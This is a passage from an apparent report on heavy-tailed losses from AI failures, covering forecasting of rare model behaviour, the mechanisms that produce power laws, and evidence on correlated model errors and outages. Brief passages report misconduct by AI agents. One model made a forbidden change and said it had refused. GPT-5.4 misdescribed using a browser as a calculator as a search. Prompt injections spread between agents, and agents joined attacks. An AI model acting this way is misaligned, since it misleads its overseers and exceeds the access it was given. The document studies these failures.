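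Very long answers are too rare to find by ordinary sampling. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest answers. It then makes small changes to those prompts, accepting only new ones whose answers are at least as long as the current cut-off, and again keeps the top 10%. Each round reaches lengths ten times rarer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, 3,700 prompts were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 3,000. The last column of the table below gives the tail exponent implied by each pair of neighbouring rows.

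| Length of answer | Share of prompts that reach it | Apparent α |
|---|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% | – |
| 1,719 tokens | 1% | 3.4 |
| 8,118 tokens | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 20,000 tokens | 0.03% | 1.2 |

The tail gets fatter towards the longest answers, whereas a lognormal tail would get thinner, with a rising apparent exponent. A mixture of short, ordinary answers and long, runaway ones could produce this pattern. Eshra and colleagues describe models that detect that they are stuck or repeating themselves but continue. In nearly every GPT-5.4 answer that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance.

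These figures are not rates for normal use. The prompts are strings of tokens that a small language model helps to generate, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Using a different small model changed one estimate by a factor of 56. The exponents were estimated from one run with four data points. A provider can limit the loss from a runaway answer by capping its length, but most of the losses that matter are harder to limit.

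Tests of AI agents come closer to measuring damage. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models 2,128 times on simulated customer-service and IT tasks and compared the database before and after each run. This reveals damage that an agent may not report. In one task, the agent had to stop and wait for a committee's approval, but in 12 of 16 runs Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and said it had refused.

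Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in only one of the 20 tasks, while the smallest model did damage in seven. But in that one task, Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and it would take 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would occur often enough to study, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

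The severity ratings in this test are flawed because each run gets the rating of its most serious single action, however many times the agent repeats it. In one run, a Mistral model reassigned 189 cases that it should have left alone, but the run was still rated "low" because reassigning one case is minor. Khurdi acknowledges this and explains that there is no defensible way to weigh the number of records affected against the kind of damage.

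An analyst could instead count the affected records, or use the prices and costs that five of the tasks include. But the count couldn't exceed the number of records the designer put in the database, so its tail would end there. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* assigns dollar losses to records of agents' actions, using past cyber and software failures as a guide. It treats the results as stress tests, not insurance rates. A tail fitted to them would partly reproduce the tail of the cyber losses, so it wouldn't be independent evidence about AI.

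### Forecasting rare behaviour

Other tests measure how often a model misbehaves. A developer may test thousands of queries before release, but users will send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from the test queries to the much larger number that users send.

The same query can produce different answers, so each query has its own probability of producing a bad one. The method estimates this probability for every test query, even if no bad answer has appeared yet, and uses the ten highest values to predict the worst query in a much larger set. Extreme-value theory suggests how the maximum should grow. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then

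−ln Q(n) = A · n^(−c)

where A and c come from a straight-line fit to the ten values. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The logarithm then shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
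| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all their set-ups. Fitting a lognormal to all the test queries did worse and underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. The largest extrapolation was a factor of 1,000, and it assumed that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers, which would not hold for attackers who adapt to the model.

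*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a related method for estimating the chance of a harmful answer to a single query. The method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference between the two versions, so 500 samples are enough to estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000.

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' misbehaviour with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had the new model write another (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 models. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

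For GPT-5.4, the worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. It occurred 21 times as often as predicted, at 35 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real system. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model, though they were more accurate than that assumption for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

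OpenAI adds that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A billion messages could contain up to 5,000 cases of a behaviour that rare.

### A power law in attempts, not in losses

Power laws also appear when models attempt the same tasks repeatedly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined results for 128 maths problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that it is still unsolved after k tries is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Yet the average of this chance over all the problems fell as a power law.

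This happens because p varies between problems. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share still unsolved after k tries is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99. If p were 0.5 for every problem, only 0.2% would remain after nine tries. The easy problems are solved quickly, so most of those left have a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows k^(−b) for large k if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). They also prove that, under mild conditions, the density must have this shape near zero to produce that result.

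They also used the distribution of p to forecast b. On simulated data, the relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the averages. However, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the fitting method consistently gives estimates that are too low. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a wide range of difficulty, which may also help explain the power law.

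The same reasoning applies to finding flaws. Testers quickly discover the common ones, but rare ones can remain undetected through a very long test. The exponent b describes how fast the number of undiscovered flaws falls as testing continues. It is unrelated to α, which describes how losses are distributed.

### Why frequency is not severity

Suppose a model fails 5,000 times in a billion messages. If every failure costs $100, the total is $500,000 and no single loss is large. If the losses instead follow a power law with α = 1.1 and a minimum of $100, the expected total is $5.5 million and the largest loss is likely to be around $230,000. A perfect forecast of the number of failures would not show which case applies. Doubling the number of failures would double the number of losses above any given size but leave α unchanged.

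Frequency does affect severity if an analyst counts all the failures of one faulty model as one common-cause event. The loss is then the failure rate times the number of uses times the average cost of a failure. A surprise like the one with calculator hacking would make such an event 21 times as costly. But a failure rate can't exceed 100%, so if a model already fails in 1% of uses, a higher rate can multiply the loss by at most 100. A much longer tail would have to come from how widely people use the model and how much each failure costs, and none of these tests measures either.

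## Processes that produce power-law losses

When a power law and a lognormal fit the losses equally well, knowing how the losses arise may help to choose between the two distributions. Several mechanisms produce power laws, and most also produce other patterns in the data besides the exponent.

### Victims of very unequal size

Losses can be fat-tailed simply because some victims are much larger than others. Company sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, which means that the share of companies larger than s is proportional to 1/s. Suppose that the largest possible loss at a company of size s is proportional to s^σ, and that a typical loss is a fair fraction of it. A loss above x then requires a company larger than some multiple of x^(1/σ). The share of companies that large is proportional to x^(−1/σ), so

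α = 1/σ

Maillart and Sornette explain the sizes of data breaches this way. They grouped breaches at 269 universities and 105 listed companies by the organisation's number of employees. In each group the tail had a cutoff, which was higher for larger organisations. The size that only 1% of breaches exceeded grew as the number of employees to the power 1.3. This predicts an α of 1/1.3, or 0.77, and the measured value was 0.7 ± 0.1.

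The match holds only if thieves who get in are about as likely to take most of an organisation's records as to take a few. If a theft ten times larger were half as likely at any given organisation, α would rise by 0.3, to about 1.07.

The explanation also assumes that large organisations are no more likely to suffer a breach than small ones, but in their 2016 paper, Wheatley and colleagues found that the frequency of breaches grew as market value to the power 0.6, and the size of the largest breaches as market value to the power 0.66. If market values follow Zipf's law, the share of victims with a market value above s then falls only as s^(−0.4), and α is 0.4/0.66, or about 0.6. That is close to the value they measured for 2007 (0.57) but well above the one for 2015 (0.37). Above a market value of $10 billion, the largest breaches stopped growing with market value, which should eventually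 cut off the tail.

The Yule process, which *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes, is a simple explanation for Zipf's law. Suppose that each new company starts with one customer, and that for every new company, m new customers join existing companies, choosing them in proportion to their current size. The exponent for company size is then 1 + 1/m, which is 1.01 if m is 100.

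### Harm that grows until something stops it

Suppose harm starts at x₀ and grows at a constant rate g, so that after time t it has reached x₀e^(gt). If it stops at a constant rate h, the chance that it is still growing after time t is e^(−ht). Harm reaches size x at time ln(x/x₀)/g, so

S(x) = e^(−h·ln(x/x₀)/g) = (x₀/x)^(h/g)

and α = h/g. Containing harm twice as fast doubles α, and so does halving its growth rate. Another way to write α is the time harm takes to double divided by the time in which half of all events stop. The mean is therefore finite only if more than half of events stop before the harm has doubled once. The table assumes that harm doubles every day.

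| Time in which half of events stop | α | Chance that harm grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.5 | 1 in 32 |
| 1 day | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 12 hours | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

This explanation needs only exponential growth and exponential waiting times, which are both common. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) considers it the strength of such arguments that they derive a surprising pattern from unsurprising ones. The growth doesn't have to be steady. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (2015) describes a general result by Reed that covers many kinds of random growth stopped or observed at a random time.

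In *On the emergence of a power law in the distribution of COVID-19*, Beare and Toda (2020) tested the explanation on confirmed cases in 2,121 US counties at the end of March 2020. The random time was how long the virus had been in each county. They estimated the growth rates and the times separately, which together implied an α of 0.936. Fitting a power law directly to the case counts gave 0.930, with a standard error of 0.081. Steady growth at the average rate would have given about 1.0, so the random variation in daily growth made the tail slightly fatter.

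Beare and Toda provide unusually good evidence for this mechanism because they measured both of its parts instead of choosing them to fit the exponent. If the virus had reached every county on the same day, random growth would have produced a lognormal distribution instead of a power law.

If a loss grows by a constant percentage per minute, its logarithm should rise in a straight line with the duration of the event. Other losses grow by a fixed amount per minute, such as Knight Capital's, which grew by about $10 million a minute. If such events have a constant chance per minute of ending, the sizes of their losses follow an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed.

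### Many factors multiplied together

A loss may be the product of many independent factors, such as the number of people exposed, the share affected and the cost to each. The logarithm of the loss is then a sum of many random terms, which tends towards a normal distribution, so the loss is roughly lognormal. If there are 100 factors and the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 10. According to *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, such a lognormal looks like a power law over more than four orders of magnitude.

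A small change turns the lognormal into a true power law. Suppose that each month a quantity doubles with probability p and otherwise halves, but never falls below 1. In the long run, as many cases must move up from any level to the next as move down. If a share q of cases is at one level and a share q′ at the level twice as high, then p·q = (1 − p)·q′. Each doubling in size therefore makes cases rarer by a factor of (1 − p)/p, and

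α = log₂((1 − p)/p)

This gives an α of 2 if p is 0.2 and 1 if p is one third. If p is a half or more, the distribution of sizes never settles.

A steady supply of new small amounts has the same effect as a floor. For example, the number of infected computers on a network might grow and shrink by random percentages but never reach zero because new infections keep arriving. Studying how the system works may show whether small values recover in this way, even when the losses fit a power law and a lognormal equally well. In a long enough record, the lognormal's apparent exponent would rise with loss size, while the exponent produced by a floor would stay constant.

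### Failures that cause other failures

In a cascade, each failure causes R others on average. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) shows that the expected number of failures in generation t is R^t. If R is below 1, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). A cascade is certain to die out if R is 1 or less, but its size follows a power law only when R is exactly 1, the critical point.

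The exponent can be derived by treating the failures as a queue and handling them one at a time. Each step removes one failure and adds R new ones on average. When R is 1, the average queue length stays at 1, if cascades that have ended count as zero. A queue that has survived n steps is typically about √n long, so about one cascade in √n must survive that long to keep the average at 1. The number of steps equals the number of failures, so S(n) is proportional to n^(−1/2), and α is ½.

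According to *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (Bouchaud, 2024), when R is slightly below 1, sizes follow the same power law up to a cutoff of around 1/(1 − R)². Beyond the cutoff, the tail falls exponentially. The last column of the table assumes that the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution.

| R | Average size | Cutoff | Chance of more than 1,000 failures |
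|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | about 10⁻⁸⁸ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 | infinite | none | 1 in 40 |

Small changes in R near 1 can therefore greatly change the risk of large cascades, but they would be hard to detect from a record of small ones. When R is above 1, some cascades stop only when too few parts are left that can fail. About 18% do so if R is 1.1. Cascades then fall into two groups, small ones and ones that affect much of the system.

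The exponent α also depends on how failures spread. If the number of failures that each failure causes has a power-law tail with exponent a between 1 and 2, so that a few failures cause very many others, α rises from ½ to 1/a. If failures spread only to their neighbours on a surface or through a solid, α falls below ½, according to *Scale Invariant Avalanches* (2011). Earthquakes, which Corral and Font-Clos use as their example, have an α of about 0.68, so the simplest cascade model doesn't match them exactly.

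Cascade durations provide a second check. Near the critical point, a cascade that lasts twice as long is typically about four times as large.

### Losses that explode near a threshold

Some systems respond more and more strongly as they approach a limit. The average wait in a simple queue, for example, is inversely proportional to spare capacity, so it doubles each time spare capacity halves. In general, suppose that the loss is y^(−m), where y is the distance from the threshold. The loss exceeds x when y is below x^(−1/m). If y is about equally likely to take any value near zero, the chance of this is proportional to x^(−1/m), so

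α = 1/m

For the queue, m and α are both 1. If m is 2, α is 0.5 and the mean is infinite. The largest losses should all have happened when the system was very close to its limit. An analyst can check this if someone recorded the load. A safety margin caps the loss. If m is 1, a rule that always keeps at least 1% of capacity spare limits the loss to ten times the loss at 10% spare.

The same mathematics can produce a power law that is not evidence of how a system works. For example, a power law in the relative changes of hospital waiting lists was taken as a sign that the lists regulate themselves, but Freckleton and Sutherland reproduced the pattern with lists that changed at random. Sornette shows in *Mechanism for Powerlaws without Self-Organization* that the pattern comes from dividing by the length of the list, which is occasionally close to zero. Losses stated as a share of revenue could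 have a tail with α = 1 for the same reason if the data include firms with almost no revenue.

### Mixtures of thin-tailed losses

Suppose that each firm's losses follow an exponential distribution, but that the rate λ, which is one divided by the firm's average loss, varies between firms. The survival function of the pooled losses is then the average of e^(−λx) over all firms. If λ has a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, this average is

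S(x) = (1 + x/b)^(−a)

which has a power-law tail with α = a. The pooled bank losses with an α of 1 in the section on operational losses are the case where a = 1. With a at 1.5 and a mean loss of 1, the chance of a loss above 10 is about 1%, which is 230 times the chance under a single exponential with the same mean.

Only the firms with very low rates, and so very high average losses, shape the far tail. The result therefore holds for any distribution of rates whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) near zero, not only the gamma. *A physical model for competition between biological speciation and extinction* similarly finds that adding exponential curves with random heights and rates gives nearly a power law. If firms' average losses have an upper limit, the pooled tail eventually falls exponentially.

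If a fat tail comes from mixing the losses of different firms, fitting each firm separately should make it disappear. When the tail comes from differences in victims' size, it is also cut off within each size group. The two processes are closely related, but a mixture can also arise among firms of the same size that differ in how careful they are.

### Systems that drive themselves to the edge

One weakness of the cascade explanation is that it is unclear why R should be close to 1. The physicist Per Bak and his colleagues proposed that some systems move toward that point on their own, which they called self-organized criticality. In their example, someone slowly drops grains of sand on a pile. The slope steepens and R rises until a landslide flattens the pile, and the process repeats.

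Bouchaud works out the sizes of landslides in a simple version of this model. A landslide of n grains is likely only when R is within about 1/√n of 1, and R is in that range for a share of the time proportional to 1/√n. This adds ½ to the exponent of ½ for a critical cascade, so α is 1. When R exceeds 1, some landslides flatten the whole pile, and these form a separate hump at the upper end of the distribution. Extrapolating the power law from smaller landslides would underestimate how often landslides flatten the whole pile.

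Other self-organized systems have different exponents. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reports that α is only about 0.19 in a model forest where trees grow at random and lightning burns whole clusters of them. Sornette, Johansen and Dornic note in *Mapping Self-Organized Criticality onto Criticality* that all such systems are driven very slowly. Sand, for example, must build up much more slowly than it slides. If the process resembles Bouchaud's sand pile, a quiet period should also follow the largest events while the slope rebuilds.

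Careful design can also produce a power law. In Carlson and Doyle's theory of highly optimized tolerance, a forester uses firebreaks to divide a forest into blocks. Firebreaks take up space, so the forester makes the blocks small where fires often start and large where they rarely do.

In a simplified version of the calculation, blocks of area A need a length of firebreak per hectare proportional to A^(−½). Expected damage per hectare is proportional to pA, where p is the local frequency of sparks. The combined cost of firebreaks and damage is lowest when A is proportional to p^(−2/3), so blocks should be 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer. If the frequency of sparks falls exponentially from one side of the forest to the other, the chance of a fire larger than A is proportional to A^(−3/2), so α is 1.5.

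Under this theory, the largest losses start where the events that trigger them are rare. The forester's design is efficient when sparks fall where the forester expected, but large fires would become common if sparks began to fall often in areas where they had been rare.

### The dispute over power blackouts

Blackouts show how hard it is to choose between these explanations. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, recount that Carreras, Dobson and colleagues found that blackout sizes followed a power law and suggested self-organized criticality as the reason. In this account, rising demand pushes a grid towards its limits, while blackouts prompt upgrades that pull it back. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) describes related work suggesting that the power law appears at a critical level of load. Highly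 optimized tolerance is another possible explanation, and *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* cites a study that applies it to blackouts.

*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) argues for a simpler explanation, that blackout sizes have a power-law tail because city populations do. When lines fail, the grid splits into islands, and the number of people without power depends mostly on the population of the largest city in an island that is short of electricity. Blackout sizes should therefore have the same α as city populations.

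Their data support this. Of 1,341 US blackouts between 2002 and 2018, 448 were above the fitted threshold of 140,000 customers. The fitted α was 1.31 ± 0.08 for these blackouts and 1.37 ± 0.08 for the populations of US cities. A critical cascade would give 0.5 and Bouchaud's sand pile would give 1, so the data are strong evidence against both simple versions. They don't rule out self-organized criticality in general, because its exponent varies from model to model.

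Simulations by Nesti and colleagues give mixed support for their explanation. In a model of the German grid, at least 90% of blackouts involved a single split, which fits their explanation better than one based on a long chain of small failures. But the model didn't produce a power law. They attribute this to the model having fewer than 600 nodes, because they estimate that a fixed network needs about 10,000 to produce one. Kornbluth and colleagues found that cascade models can produce either a power law or two separate groups, very small blackouts and very large ones, depending on how much overload the lines tolerate and how they fail.

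How much prevention can help depends on which explanation is right. If city sizes determine α, improving the grid makes large blackouts rarer but leaves α unchanged. In the model by Nesti and colleagues, running lines at up to 70% of their emergency limit instead of 90% would prevent less than a third of large blackouts, if the grid still split in the same places. They therefore suggest spending more on local generation and storage, which would help people get through a blackout. In the cascade model, by contrast, reducing R from 0.99 to 0.9 makes a cascade of more than 1,000 failures about 1,700 times rarer.

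### What thins a tail

Adding up many small, independent harms produces a thin tail. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (Sornette, 2007) gives this as the usual justification for the normal distribution. Suppose that 10,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of losing $100. The expected total is $10,000, and the chance that it exceeds $20,000 is less than one in 10¹⁸. If there is instead a 1% chance of a shared fault that costs every customer $100, the expected total is still $10,000, but there is a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The total is also fat-tailed if the individual losses are fat-tailed, even when they are independent.

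A limited number of potential victims thins the tail as well, but only close to the limit. In an epidemic, growth slows as fewer people remain to infect. If harm starts with one victim out of N, slows down in this way and stops at a constant rate h, then

S(x) = ((N − x)/(x(N − 1)))^(h/g)

A finite population only slightly lowers the chance of losses well below its size. With a million potential victims and h equal to g, the chance of more than 100,000 victims is 10% lower than under a power law without a limit, and the chance of more than 900,000 is 90% lower.

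Feedback can thin the tail at much smaller losses. Suppose harm grows exponentially at rate g, but larger harm attracts more attention, so the rate at which it stops, h, is proportional to its size x, with h = kx. The chance of stopping per extra dollar of loss is then kx/(gx), or k/g, which is the same at every size, so the tail is exponential. For example, let h equal g when the loss reaches $1 million. If h then stays constant, one in ten of these losses goes on to exceed $10 million. If h keeps rising in proportion to the loss, only about one in 8,100 does. If large events instead overwhelm the people who should stop them, h falls as the loss grows, and the tail is fatter than a power law with the initial exponent.

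Damping can also work continuously. In a simple model that Bouchaud describes, random shocks push a system away from equilibrium and it returns at a rate κ. Its distance from equilibrium follows a normal distribution with a variance proportional to 1/κ. The tail is thin for any positive κ, but halving κ doubles both the variance and the recovery time. Slower recovery from small disturbances is therefore a warning sign that the damping has weakened.

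A response that depends on recent losses can bring a system to the critical point, where cascade sizes follow a power law. Bouchaud gives the example of a virus with an R above 1. People take precautions when cases rise and relax when they fall, so R may settle close to 1, the critical value. A response that grows with the current loss, as in the example with h = kx, instead produces a thin tail.

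### Why an exponent does not identify its cause

Maillart and Sornette's explanation of data breaches predicts an α of 0.77. Other processes can produce the same value:

| Process | Setting that gives α = 0.77 |
|---|---|
| Unequal victims | The largest loss grows as size to the power 1.3 |
| Growth until something stops it | Half of events stop within 1.3 doubling times |
| Random doubling and halving above a floor | The quantity doubles 37% of the time |
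| Critical cascade | The number of failures each one causes has a power-law tail with exponent 1.3 |
| Response near a threshold | The loss is proportional to distance to the power −1.3 |
| Mixture of exponentials | The rates have a gamma distribution with shape 0.77 |

These settings are all plausible, so a good fit with an α of 0.77 is weak evidence for any one process. In *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*, Sornette lists 14 mechanisms that produce power laws, some of which are variants of the same idea. He criticises scientists who stop once their model reproduces the exponent, and says they should test the model's other predictions.

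Some of those tests are simple if the record includes each event's duration and each victim's size as well as the loss. If harm doubles daily from the same starting point, a six-day event should cause eight times the loss of a three-day event, compared with only about four times in a critical cascade. If the long tail comes from differences in victims' size, it should disappear among organisations of similar size.

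## Whether AI failures and misuse work through these processes

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that many firms depend on the same few AI providers and that different models often make the same mistakes. There is much less evidence that AI failures spread from system to system, or that they grow faster than people can stop them. Large common-cause events are therefore plausible, but it is less clear that their sizes would follow a power law.

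### A few providers and shared mistakes

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, reports that three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites this figure and adds that three companies supply about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, sees this concentration as a possible source of systemic risk. A single bank can't tell from its own operations how many of its competitors rely on the same model.

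Concentration makes the largest possible event bigger but doesn't by itself produce a power law. Suppose that three providers serve 35%, 27% and 18% of firms, and that 20 small ones serve 1% each. If every provider is equally likely to have a fault that hits all its customers, 20 faults in 23 affect 1% of firms and the other three affect at least 18%. Comparing only the shares of faults that affect at least 1% and at least 18% of firms would give an α of 0.7, but no fault affects between 1% and 18% of firms, or more than 35%.

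*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives two reasons why a failure might affect fewer customers than a provider's market share suggests: each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Two recent outages cast some doubt on both reasons. On 23 November 2026, errors rose on all of Anthropic's main models at once, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Different models can fail together because they share infrastructure, and *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) identifies infrastructure as the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language model services.

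In the other outage, on 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down for some users, according to complaints on the monitoring site Downdetector reported in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* (Kapoor, 2026). Complaints alone can't show whether the problems overlapped because the services shared a supplier, because users switched services and overloaded the next one, or by chance.

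A backup also helps only if someone notices the failure. A confident wrong answer doesn't trigger an alarm, and a second model may give the same answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and more accurate models shared more of their errors even when they came from different companies.

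How often pairs of models fail together can understate how often all models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to how often each pair failed together predicted that all would fail on only 2.3% of problems. With so few shared failures, the 95% range for the true rate is 3.0% to 8.1%.

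Some of the 17 may be faults in the test, such as a wrong answer key. Chen had to re-mark every answer after finding that the first grading program mis-scored some models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four GPT and Claude models all got the same six of 46 science questions wrong, and the paper also lists flawed questions as a possible explanation. Even so, the results give some support to the warning in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that agents built on the same model can fail together on the same inputs. If they do, adding more of them as a safeguard may achieve little.

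Models have also behaved alike in simulated trading. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 market situations, then removed the part of each response explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Averaging any number of these models could cut the variance of the remainder by at most about half, whereas averaging ten independent models would cut it by 90%. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, although 21 pairs are too few to rule out a small one.

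When these similar models had good information, adding more of them to a simulated market brought prices closer to the true value. But when every model received commentary wrongly claiming that the true value was overstated by 25% to 30%, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, caution against condemning a shared algorithm by analogy with a single crop that one disease can destroy. They doubt that sharing an algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out of every job or loan. A simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests otherwise. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Part of that difference is legitimate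 because some applicants were a worse fit.

These studies measure how often models err together, but not how much loss the errors cause. A shared mistake becomes one large loss only if many people rely on it at about the same time. This can easily happen in a financial market, but is less likely when thousands of offices ask unrelated questions.

### How long failures last

When harm grows exponentially until something stops it, α is the doubling time divided by the time it takes half of events to stop. Nobody seems to have measured both times for the same kind of AI failure. In the best-documented cases, a fault instead reaches all users of a system at once and continues until someone notices.

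| Failure | What it affected | Time until someone noticed or fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in Claude models, November 2026 | Requests to all the main models | 18 minutes to a fix, 78 minutes to normal service |
| Update that made GPT-4o too flattering, 2025 | The model's users | About a week |
| Mismatched search component at one company | Answers based on its documents | Nine days |

The third case comes from *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), a study of 150 incidents in working AI systems. A scheduled job had changed the model that indexed a company's documents but not the one that processed queries. The system then retrieved irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them until a user complained.

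If harm builds up at a steady rate, the size of the loss depends on how long the fault lasts. If 95% of faults were obvious and lasted an hour on average, while 5% were silent and lasted nine days on average, the silent faults would cause 92% of the harm. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a study of services that pass requests to several AI providers, found that the most severe failures were silent.

That concentration still isn't a fat tail. If people detect silent faults at a constant rate, only about one in 440,000 would last more than 90 days. A power law would require detection rates to vary much more widely, with some faults almost nobody could notice. Slightly wrong credit decisions might be an example of such faults, but there is no good record of how long they last.

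Duration is also a poor measure of severity when the harm per hour varies. The longest of these November incidents, which lasted 164 hours, was a Claude add-in missing from Microsoft Office for some people with personal accounts, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026).

Exponential growth is more plausible for hostile agents and for malicious instructions that copy themselves. If an attack doubled every hour and defenders stopped half of these attacks within a day, the exponent α would be about 0.04. Nearly every attack would then grow until it ran out of victims, so the number of possible victims would affect the size of losses far more than α would.

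The known cases don't show such growth. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes an autonomous agent that took two hours to gain full access to the database of McKinsey's internal AI platform, which has more than 40,000 users. That is fast for an attack on one target, but it doesn't show how quickly an attack would spread to others.

### Failures that pass between agents

Failures pass between the parts of a single AI system. *Compound AI System Reliability* examined ten incidents in which a tool responded too slowly, and in eight of them the slow tool cut the whole system's output by 60% to 80% within minutes. Failures in retrieving documents also made errors in the generated text 2.3 times as likely. The 2.3 is not an estimate of the cascade model's R, which is the number of further failures each failure causes. A cascade inside one company's system also doesn't spread beyond that system.

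Evidence of cascades between organisations is mostly experimental. Researchers have built prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) that spread from one agent to the next. In another experiment, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it fake. They then became overconfident because they treated their agreement as confirmation instead of checking independently.

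*Underwriting the Agent Economy* found no case, as of July 2026, in which failures among interacting agents had lasted long or caused a catastrophic loss. But it estimates that at most 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time, so the lack of evidence is only partly reassuring. The OpenAI test in which about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face may be closer to a cascade, but one event can't show how many other agents each agent typically draws in.

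More contact between agents could make cascades dangerous even if no agent becomes less secure. Suppose a compromised agent contacts 20 others before someone stops it, and each contact has a 4% chance of compromising the recipient. Each compromised agent then compromises 0.8 others on average (R = 0.8), and the average outbreak involves five agents. With 30 contacts, R rises to 1.2, and about 31% of outbreaks would keep growing until they ran short of vulnerable agents. Companies could estimate R from their logs by tracing each compromised agent to the one that compromised it.

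### Attackers, large targets and patches

Criminals choose their victims, and large organisations have more to steal. The explanation based on unequal victim size therefore fits misuse better than accidental failures. AI could make attacks cheaper, so that small victims become worth attacking, which would add small losses without changing the tail much. It could also make attacks good enough to defeat the best-guarded organisations, which would raise the largest possible loss.

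Defenders can also act first. In November 2021, Alibaba Cloud's security team reported a critical flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a huge number of other programs. Although word of the flaw leaked early, the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) found that attackers had generally exploited it less than many experts predicted. AI played no part in this case, but attackers who use AI would look for the same kind of flaw.

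Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, since thieves have no reason to disclose them. Still, the case shows that a very widespread flaw can lead to fewer attacks than experts expect. The number of victims depends partly on how quickly sites install a fix and how soon attacks begin. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable sites install a fix every two days. An attack that starts within two days can reach more than half of the sites that were vulnerable at the start, while one that starts after two weeks can reach less than 1%.

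If mass attacks have a constant daily chance of starting and the median wait is 20 days, there is a 7% chance that one starts while more than half of the sites are still open to attack. If AI cuts the median wait to two days, the chance rises to 50%. The largest possible attack is the same size in both cases, so a record of past attacks could look mild until attackers became faster.

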